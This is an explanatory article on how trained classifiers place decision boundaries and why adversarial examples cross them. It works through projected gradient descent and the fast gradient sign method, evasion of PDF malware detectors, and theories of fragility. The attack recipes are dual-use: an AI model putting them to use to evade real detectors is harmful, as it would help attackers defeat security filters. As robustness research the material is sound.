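# How classifiers learn decision boundaries, and why those boundaries can be exploited by deception

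## How training places a decision boundary, and how an input is moved across it

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into two classes, and an image classifier may sort photographs into a thousand. Most classifiers are trained on labelled examples. The training procedure compares the model's predictions with the correct labels and adjusts the model until they mostly agree. The trained model assigns a class to every possible input, including those nobody has tried, and so divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each class. The borders between these regions are the model's decision boundaries.

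Decision boundaries usually run very close to ordinary inputs. Someone who knows which way to push can move a photograph across a boundary with a change too small for a viewer to notice, turning a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 conference tutorial, Mądry and Kolter showed a picture that a classifier labelled "pig" with 91% confidence. After they added a chosen pattern, multiplied by 0.005, the classifier labelled it "airliner" with 99% confidence. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, meaning an input altered so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. Two groups demonstrated the effect in neural networks in 2013, and theorists are still working out how general it is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Why the boundaries lie so close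 remains in dispute, but the competing explanations all rely on the same account of how training places a boundary, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### From numbers to a loss

A classifier works on numbers, so every input first becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a dataset used in much of the early research, are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each becomes a vector of 784 numbers. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and experimenters often rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in its vector. The distance between two points depends on how much their pixel values differ, which does not always match how different the images look to a person.

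The model computes one raw score per class, called a logit, from the input vector. A linear model computes each logit as w·x + b. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products, and then adds a constant b, called the bias. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers and passes each layer's results through a simple nonlinear function before the next layer, so its logits can vary nonlinearly with the input. Both kinds of model predict the class with the largest logit.

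A bare answer is no use for training, because it generally stays the same when a weight changes slightly. The softmax function gives something smoother. It turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two classes, only the difference z between the logits matters, and the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Logistic regression is a linear model with this output.

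The loss measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines supervised training as feeding labelled data to an algorithm that optimises the model to minimise such a loss.

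For neural networks the algorithm is nearly always some form of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. The algorithm takes a short step the other way, recomputes the gradient and steps again:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(x, y; θ)

Here θ is all the weights and biases together, L is the loss on input x with label y, and η is the step size. Large networks have millions of weights or more, but the chain rule computes the whole gradient in one pass from the output layer back to the first.

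### One training step by hand

Suppose a logistic regression model has two input numbers, no bias, and weights that start at (0, 0). Its only training example is x = (2, 1), labeled "positive", and the step size is 0.5.

1. The score is 0 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the probability of "positive" is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69.
2. For this model the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights works out to (p − y)x, where y is 1 for a positive label. That gives (0.5 − 1) × (2, 1) = (−1, −0.5).
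3. The new weights are (0, 0) − 0.5 × (−1, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.25).
4. The score is now 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. The probability has risen to 0.78 and the loss has dropped to 0.25.

With weights of zero, every input scored the same, so the model had no meaningful boundary. After the first step, the boundary is the line 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 0, with the example on the positive side. Further training can raise the model's confidence without moving this boundary. A second step on the same example would increase the probability to 0.86 but leave the line unchanged, because both weights grow in the same proportion.

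### The boundary and the distance to it

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs at which their scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). If a third class scores higher than both, the tie doesn't affect the classifier's answer, so only ties for the highest score matter. In *Neural Expansion* (2026), which uses the same idea, an input moving along a straight path reaches the boundary at the first point where a wrong class's logit equals the true class's logit.

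In a linear two-class model the border is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. The distance from an input x to it is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of the weight vector. The reasoning is short. Moving along w changes the score by ‖w‖₂ for each unit of distance, no other direction changes it faster, and the move has to use up a score of size |w·x + b|. In the worked example the distance is 1.25 / 0.56, or about 2.24. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also gives the smallest perturbation (the change added to the input) that gets there, −f(x)w / ‖w‖². Here that is (−2, −1), which takes the example to the origin. A linear model with many classes has one flat border for each rival class, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compute the distance to each of them and take the shortest.

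The boundaries of a neural network curve, and computing the exact distance is intractable. The usual way round this is to treat the network as linear in the neighbourhood of x. Elsayed and colleagues arrive at

distance ≈ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q

in which the gradients of the two scores with respect to the input take the place of the weights. (The subscript q depends on how one measures the size of a change, of which more below.) The *DeepFool* method applies the approximation repeatedly: jump to where the border ought to be, linearise again from there, jump again, until the answer flips.

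The fraction contains two quantities that are both called the margin. Its numerator is a gap between outputs, while its value is a distance between inputs. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls the first the logit margin and reserves "margin" for the second, which is what the word means here unless otherwise specified. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists a third usage, the distance to the boundary in one of the network's hidden layers. Confusing the first two makes it easy to overrate a classifier. Multiplying both weights in the worked example by ten raises the probability of "positive" above 0.99999, but the example is still 2.24 from the boundary.

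### What training leaves open

Training computes the loss only at the training examples. Suppose the worked example had started from weights (−0.5, 1) instead of (0, 0). The score of (2, 1) is again 0, the gradient is again (−1, −0.5), and the step leads to weights of (0, 1.25). The score is then 1.25 and the probability 0.78, so the two models have the same loss. But the second model's border is the horizontal axis, which is only 1 away from the example instead of 2.24. The closer border comes from the starting weights, which differ from (0, 0) in a direction that doesn't affect the example's score, so training on that example alone doesn't correct the difference.

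A real training set constrains the boundary far more than a single example does, but more than one boundary can still fit it. The form of the model determines which boundaries are possible (a linear model can produce only flat ones). Which of these training produces depends on the optimiser, its starting weights and step size, and the loss. Elsayed and colleagues trained a four-layer network on a two-dimensional toy problem for 10,000 steps with cross-entropy, and then again with a loss that penalises short distances to the boundary. Both runs classified every training point correctly, but they produced visibly different boundaries.

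The training objective doesn't require a network to classify inputs near a training example correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the expectation that a network would still give the right class a high probability within some small radius of a training input, and its experiments contradicted this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a drawing in which a straight line easily separates two groups of dots but cuts through the small squares drawn around some of them. A boundary that doesn't cut through the squares has to wind between them, and a model needs more capacity to represent it.

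Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Inputs built to cause errors almost never appear among these examples, so a model can fail on all such inputs without lowering its test score. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network that reached 99.2% accuracy on the test digits. When they shifted each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the loss, accuracy dropped to 6.4%. (This is a large change for MNIST, visible as grey smudging.) In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because the classifier that is more accurate on clean data may be less accurate under attack.

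Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, concluded more broadly that even classifiers with excellent test results have not learned the concepts that make a label correct. This goes somewhat beyond the accuracy figures, which show that a model can score well on ordinary inputs using a method that fails on very similar ones, but not what that method is.

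### The same derivative, applied to the input

The computation that gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights can continue one step further back to give the gradient with respect to the input. In the worked example, the weight gradient is (p − y)x and the input gradient is (p − y)w, where p − y is the error term. Training lowers the loss by subtracting the weight gradient from the weights, and an attacker raises it by adding the input gradient to the input.

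Gradient descent moves the decision boundary during training, and lecture slides from the Interactive Audio Lab introduce attacks as moving a data point instead. The code in the University of Toronto course notes *Adversarial Examples* applies this idea by using Adam, a common training algorithm, to adjust a small noise image over 1,000 steps with the usual cross-entropy loss. This attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for that label. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and accepts any wrong class that results.

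There has to be a limit on the change, or the attacker could simply replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. Researchers set it by choosing a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a budget ε, the largest size allowed. The two most common norms are these:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, in other words straight-line distance. The attacker may spend an L2 budget on a few pixels or spread it over all of them.
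- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Under an L∞ budget every pixel may move, but none by more than ε.

The usual limit on perturbations to colour images is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, so each pixel value may rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 levels, about 3% of the range. Mądry and colleagues used this limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image holds 3,072 numbers, and changing them all by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7. Biggio and Roli write that L2 and L∞ attacks tend to leave a faint blur over the whole image, while a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, produces scattered, strongly altered pixels. In every case, the pixel values must also stay within their valid range.

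The distance to the border also depends on the choice of norm, which the subscript q accounts for in the formula of Elsayed and colleagues. For an L2 perturbation, the denominator is the L2 length of the gradient difference, and for an L∞ perturbation, it is the sum of the absolute values of its components. In the worked example, the border is 2.24 away in L2 and 1.25 / 0.75, or about 1.67, in L∞. None of these norms measures what a person sees, and Mądry and colleagues leave richer notions of similarity to future work.

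### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack for an attacker who has the model's weights is projected gradient descent (PGD). Its untargeted L∞ form works as follows.

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input, using the correct label.
3. Keep only the sign of each component, multiply by a step size α, and add the result to the input. Each number whose gradient is not zero moves up or down by exactly α.
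4. Project back into the budget: wherever a number has strayed more than ε from its original value, return it to the limit. Clip anything outside the legal range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and check whether the answer has changed.

In the L2 form, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection moves any point more than ε from the original straight back towards it until the distance is ε. The method is called descent even though it raises the loss, because it is descent on the negative of the loss. The sign form with a single step of size ε from the original input is the fast gradient sign method, the attack that produced the 6.4% above.

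We start from the original input and use the trained model from the worked example, which has weights (0.5, 0.25), with a budget of 2 and a step size of 0.75. Both components of the gradient are negative at every step, so each step lowers both numbers in the input.

| Stage | Input | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Step 1 | (1.25, 0.25) | 0.69 | 0.67 |
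| Step 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Step 3, before projection | (−0.25, −1.25) | −0.44 | 0.39 |
| Step 3, after projection | (0, −1) | −0.25 | 0.44 |

The third step exceeds the budget, so the projection shortens it, but the input still ends on the negative side. No attack could have succeeded with a budget under 1.67.

PGD takes many short steps because a network's gradient changes from point to point. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so one large step would work as well. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255, taking seven during training and twenty in their hardest test. The loss around an image has many separate peaks, and the search could easily stop on a low one. To check for this, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers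 conjectured from this that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, and an adversarial example may still exist near an input on which PGD fails.

### The first demonstrations

By 2013 researchers had known for about a decade that spammers could evade linear filters, and some hoped that nonlinear models would hold up better. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli recall that in a study that year, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the model's nonlinearity. Biggio and others suspected that the attack did poorly because it was suited to linear models, and that following the gradient of the actual classifier would work better. They tested this idea in a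 paper co-authored with Šrndić and Laskov.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack on detectors that represented a PDF by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in it. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase the counts. Against a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with the flat boundary that has the largest margin, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. Because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, the attack raised the count of the most heavily weighted keyword until it reached its cap, then moved on to the next.

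Neural networks at first looked harder to evade, but only because the search stalled far from the boundary, where their output was almost flat and the gradient was close to zero. Biggio and colleagues added a second term that drew each malicious file towards known legitimate ones, and the search then succeeded far more often. They also meant the term to keep the search from drifting into parts of the input space with no training data, where training has done little to constrain the score and the attacker cannot count on the outcome. They advised attackers to push well past the boundary, since a defender can catch a file that barely crosses it by slightly adjusting the threshold.

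According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to find out what neural networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a different class. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a method for altering an image x so that a network gives it a chosen wrong label l. The method looks for a perturbation r that minimises c|r| + loss(x + r, l) while keeping the pixels of x + r between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the network's answer towards l, and c sets the balance between them. It minimises the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, and searches for a value of c that produces the wrong label. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the method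 produced altered photographs, all of which the network labelled "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

The MNIST results are more informative because they include a comparison with random noise. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified none of its training digits and 1.64% of the test digits. Deliberately chosen perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, while random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. In one demonstration with noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable, about half were still classified correctly. Depth does not create the weakness, since plain linear classifiers were also vulnerable. One with a test error of 7.4% fell to zero accuracy at a distortion of 0.062.

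The researchers guessed that the errors sit in isolated pockets that random sampling rarely hits, and they noticed that many of their examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that natural images lie near the boundary with high probability, yet networks tolerate random noise rather well. A satisfactory explanation has to show both why the boundary is close and why a step in a random direction seldom reaches it.

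### What the attacker can see

The attacks above mostly assume full access: the attacker sees the weights and can compute gradients exactly. NIST calls this white-box access and explains its use in research as a test against the worst case, which is a fair reason even though few outsiders have the weights of a commercial system. (Developers who publish their weights hand full access to everyone.)

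An attacker with score access cannot see inside the model but can send it inputs, called queries, and read the score or probability of every class. Small differences between the scores of similar inputs show which changes raise a score, so the attacker can estimate the gradient instead of computing it. With label-only access, each query returns only the winning class. Most small changes to an input don't change that label, so the attacker learns something definite only when a query lands on the other side of a boundary. NIST classifies both as black-box attacks, calling them score-based and decision-based, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

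An attacker without full access to the target can also train a surrogate model, a stand-in that they control completely, and attack that. Biggio and colleagues tried this in 2013. With a surrogate trained on 100 PDF files, a fifth of the size of the original training set, they evaded the target nearly as often as with full access. The attacker was still well informed, because they knew the type of classifier and the keywords it counted, and the target itself had labeled the files. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

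## The view that many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model adds up thousands of small contributions, so an attacker who shifts all of them slightly in the same direction can change the total a lot without changing any single input value noticeably. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' complexity, as when Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lie in isolated pockets.

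### One small push per pixel

The argument starts from the precision of the data. An ordinary image file stores only whole pixel levels, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer to two images that differ by less than one level everywhere. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation η to an input x of a linear model. The score changes from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·η. The extra term is a sum with one product per coordinate, and under an L∞ budget the attacker can choose each product separately. Moving each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score the most:

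η = −ε sign(w), which gives w·η = −ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = −ε‖w‖₁

If the weights have an average size of m, the score falls by εmn. The drop grows with the number of coordinates, n, even though the limit on the change to each coordinate, ε, stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", because the model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when the image contains much stronger signals.

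The same reasoning leads to the fast gradient sign method, the single-step version of PGD. Close to x, a network's loss is roughly L(x) + η·∇ₓL, so the perturbation that raises it the most is

η = ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y; θ))

The method needs only one gradient computation, whereas the earlier L-BFGS attack needed a long search. In logistic regression, the formula reduces to −ε sign(w) for a positive example, and no other perturbation that changes each input feature by at most ε increases the loss more.

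### Chosen signs and random signs

Take an image of 3,072 pixel values, the size used in CIFAR-10, and a linear model whose weights are all either 0.02 or −0.02. The image has a score of 1.5, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.82. With a budget of 8/255, the chosen perturbation lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.93. The new score is −0.43, the probability is 0.39, and the answer has flipped. (This ignores pixels that are already at the end of their range.)

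If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, roughly half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. One group typically outnumbers the other by about √3,072, or 55, so the score shifts by about 0.035. The shift from a random perturbation would have to be 43 standard deviations from its average to flip the answer.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved in general that random noise has to be larger than a chosen perturbation to change a linear classifier's output. The factor is proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, because a random direction has a component of only about 1/√d along the weight vector. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers if the boundaries between pairs of classes are flat enough near the input. It also shows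 that an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one that works in the full space. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation has to be only about ten times as large.

Training with random noise also does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with a random ±ε added to each pixel and another on digits with uniform noise. The fast gradient sign method still caused error rates of 86.2% on the first and 90.4% on the second, compared with 89.4% on a network trained on clean digits. Such noise changes any weighted sum by zero on average, so the noisy training images hardly ever contained the harmful direction.

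The √d factor explains the tolerance of random noise that Szegedy and colleagues observed, but because it is a ratio, it doesn't give the distance to the boundary. A linear classifier has the same ratio whether its boundary is very far from the data or right beside it.

### How far the linear picture fits networks

Neural networks are nonlinear, but their designers favour components that are close to linear because gradient descent trains them more easily. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a linear attack to work on them. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a purely linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When the researchers moved a digit steadily along the attack direction, the logits followed nearly straight segments. The wrong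 answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which is evidence against the view that adversarial examples occupy small isolated pockets.

For contrast, the researchers tried a radial basis function network, which assigns high confidence only near learned centres. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%. Radial basis function units generalise poorly, though, and every strongly nonlinear model they built to resist perturbation had a high error on its training data.

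*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the strongest version of the argument for deep networks and corrects the rate of growth. The drop of εmn is proportional to n only if the average weight m stays the same as inputs are added. In practice, engineers start each layer with weights of a typical size of about 1/√n, which keeps the signal steady from layer to layer. (The 0.02 in the example above is close to 1/√3,072, or 0.018.) The total effect then grows with n × 1/√n, or √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for untrained networks built from the common ReLU units, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

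Their proof doesn't cover trained networks, so they tested those. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network of the same capacity at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients grew roughly in proportion to √d and the networks became more vulnerable. In a separate test with changes limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, the average gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, even against attacks that take many steps. This suggests that the linear approximation explains most of the vulnerability to changes this small.

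The researchers also tried adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. As they made the perturbations stronger, the effect of image size shrank and eventually vanished, though accuracy had begun to fall by then.

Real photographs show a similar trend. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image collections, each shrunk to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side, and found that larger images were easier to attack. For one model that classified vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel that was enough for a successful attack on 90% of images fell by more than three-quarters from the smallest size to the largest. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

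### The leaning boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original argument leaves out growth in the score. As the number of pixels increases, the score grows along with the effect of the perturbation, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. The worked example instead fixes the score at 1.5, which amounts to assuming that the boundary is near. With a score of 15, the same perturbation would not change the answer.

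They trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, once on the original 28 by 28 digits and once on digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 norm of the perturbation that fooled each on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the larger perturbation was spread over 51 times as many pixels, so the typical change per pixel stayed at about 0.16. The result probably differs from the one for enlarged CIFAR-10 images because of how the weights line up with the image. An untrained network has random weights, so most contributions to the score cancel and the score doesn't grow with image size, whereas in a well-regularised digit classifier the contributions reinforce each other and the score grows.

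Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear model has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class puts weights near zero on the left half and equal weights on the right half. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and changing it further produces an ordinary image of the other class. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and a large number of inputs are not enough to make a classifier fragile.

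On their account, the direction of the weight vector is what matters. As an illustration, two groups of dots lie on a flat sheet of paper, one on the left and one on the right. The boundary is an upright wall between them that meets the paper in a line. If the wall leans over while that line stays in place, every dot remains on the same side, so accuracy on the dots doesn't change. But the wall now hangs low over one group and runs just beneath the other, so a dot can cross it by moving slightly up or down, off the paper. A dot that was one unit from the upright wall is cos θ units away once the wall has leaned by an angle θ, which is 0.16 units at 81 degrees and 0.02 at 89.

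The sheet of paper stands for the directions in which the data vary, and height for a direction in which they don't. Real data usually vary a little in every direction, so tilting the boundary reduces accuracy somewhat, but the loss can be tiny. In one calculation by Tanay and Griffin, the variance along the height direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 then changes the classification of 0.2% of the points.

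Fitting exceptions during training can produce such a tilt. The researchers replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, which no rule can classify better than chance. When a support vector machine was allowed to misclassify some training images, its weight vector was within 3 degrees of the line joining the two class averages. When it had to fit every training image, it used faint accidental patterns to separate the noise images, and its weight vector was 87 degrees from that line. The perturbations that fooled this second classifier were barely visible and looked like static, as they do for deep networks.

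The same thing happened with the digits, where weaker regularisation (less pressure towards a simple boundary) moved the angle from about 4 degrees to 83. Test error was lowest at an angle in between. PCA whitening, a standard preprocessing step that rescales the data until every direction has the same variance, produced an extreme case. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

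Tanay and Griffin proposed that overfitting causes a nonlinear version of this tilt in deep networks, but they tested only linear models. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 study that found some adversarial examples within the ordinary variation of the data (on the paper, in the picture above). If that finding holds, tilting can't be the whole explanation.

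### Compressed features

Given this objection, the linear argument doesn't explain why the weight vector would point in a bad direction. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They also reject the gap between chosen and random changes as an explanation, because even an optimal classifier has that gap. Instead, they compare the smallest perturbation that fools a network with the smallest that fools the best possible classifier, and find that the first can be as little as 1/√d of the second.

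Their main theorem concerns artificial data. Start with d random vectors in d dimensions, with every entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each input is the sum of all d vectors, each taken with a plus or a minus sign, which gives 2^d possible inputs. The label is the sign of the last vector. The network may have many layers, but all of them are linear, and the theorem assumes that its outputs are exactly +1 and −1, in the right places, on every one of the 2^d inputs. With a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, two things are then true:

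- Any two inputs with different labels are at least α√d apart, where α is a constant. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest of the 2^d inputs therefore tolerates any perturbation shorter than half that distance.
- A perturbation no longer than a constant D, which doesn't depend on d, flips the network's answer.

In the proof, the signs of the first d − 1 vectors are irrelevant to the label, so they must not affect the score. The network's weight vector must therefore be perpendicular to all of those vectors, which leaves only one possible direction. The last vector has a length of about √d, but its component along this direction typically has a length of around 1. An attacker has to overcome only this component, which is the compressed feature.

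This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Only one weight vector can produce the exact outputs required on every input, so any linear model that meets the condition is equally fragile, however it was trained. The optimal classifier compares the input with 2^d stored points and is not linear, so part of the gap comes from using a linear model on this data.

Another theorem covers nonlinear networks, but only for very small changes around a single input. It gives the same factor if the network's gradients and the difference between the classes behave like independent random vectors. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so this amounts to assuming the misalignment that needs explaining.

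Gao and colleagues trained linear networks on the artificial data with d = 12, after enlarging the irrelevant vectors fivefold. They measured the compression ratio, the share of the last vector that the weights pick up. In nine of ten runs with perfect training accuracy, the ratio was close to the predicted value (for example, 0.17 against 0.15). In the tenth, it was 0.78 against a prediction of 0.07, so a network can classify every training point correctly without learning the weight vector that the theorem assumes. Small nonlinear networks had ratios of about 0.33.

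The tests on real images are much smaller. For MNIST, the researchers erased part of a 7 until the network classified it as a 1, and took half the distance between the two images as the change needed to alter a person's answer. Across five digits, the attack needed between 25% and 82% of that change. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they paired four pictures of English springers with the nearest pictures of Afghan hounds. The attack needed 6% to 8% of half the distance between each pair. But photographs of different dogs also differ in pose and background, so half the distance between them is a poor estimate of the change needed to fool an optimal classifier. The title of a short version, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), is more cautious and fits this evidence better.

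The theorem answers part of Tanay and Griffin's objection. It describes data on which an accurate linear model with exact outputs must have a badly placed boundary, because cancelling the irrelevant variation also removes nearly all of the useful signal. The data vary very little in the one direction left, so "compressed feature" and "tilted boundary" describe the same thing. Overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin suspected in deep networks, can't be the cause here, because the training set contains every possible input.

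The theorem doesn't establish that photographs resemble this data. In the problem with black and white half-images, the noise and the signal occupy different pixels, so ignoring the noise loses no signal and no compression occurs. Where natural images fall between these two cases depends on which of their patterns predict the label, and the boundary a network learns depends on which of the many possible solutions gradient descent tends to find.

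## The view that models rely on real but fragile patterns

Some patterns in photographs predict the correct label well but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers use such patterns because ordinary training rewards only accuracy, and that attackers succeed by altering them. Tanay and Griffin had suspected that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks in harmful directions. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, those directions carry real information about the class, and a model that ignored them would make more mistakes on ordinary images.

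### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. The product is positive whenever the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so the average measures how well the feature correlates with the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

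E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can make that correlation negative by altering the inputs. The feature then points, on average, to the wrong class.

For a linear feature w·x with correlation ρ to the label, the worst L∞ perturbation of size ε reduces the correlation to ρ − ε‖w‖₁. If ρ is 0.3 and the perturbation can shift the feature by 0.8, the correlation under attack is −0.5.

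Relying on a fragile feature can make a classifier more accurate. Suppose each input has two independent, normally distributed numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only the second is right 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40 and an accuracy of 99%. Its boundary is only 0.125 from the average input of each class, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the first number. The boundary is tilted like Tanay and Griffin's, but straightening this one would lower accuracy by 15 points.

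Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this kind with two normally distributed classes. They proved that adversarial training with a small L2 budget makes the model overestimate the variance in each direction, so it relies less on directions with low variance.

### Images filtered through a robust model

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so the researchers used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the first image. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. They had picked the starting image at random, so whatever remained of it should not have helped to predict that label. They then trained a new network normally on the adjusted images and tested it on unmodified test images.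 For comparison, they made a second set of images with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
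| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The first three networks were all trained in the ordinary way, so the third network's robustness must come from its training images. That network withstood attacks of up to 2,500 steps, though it was far less robust than networks trained adversarially.

Later tests used L∞ attacks and found less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, measured about 12% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%.

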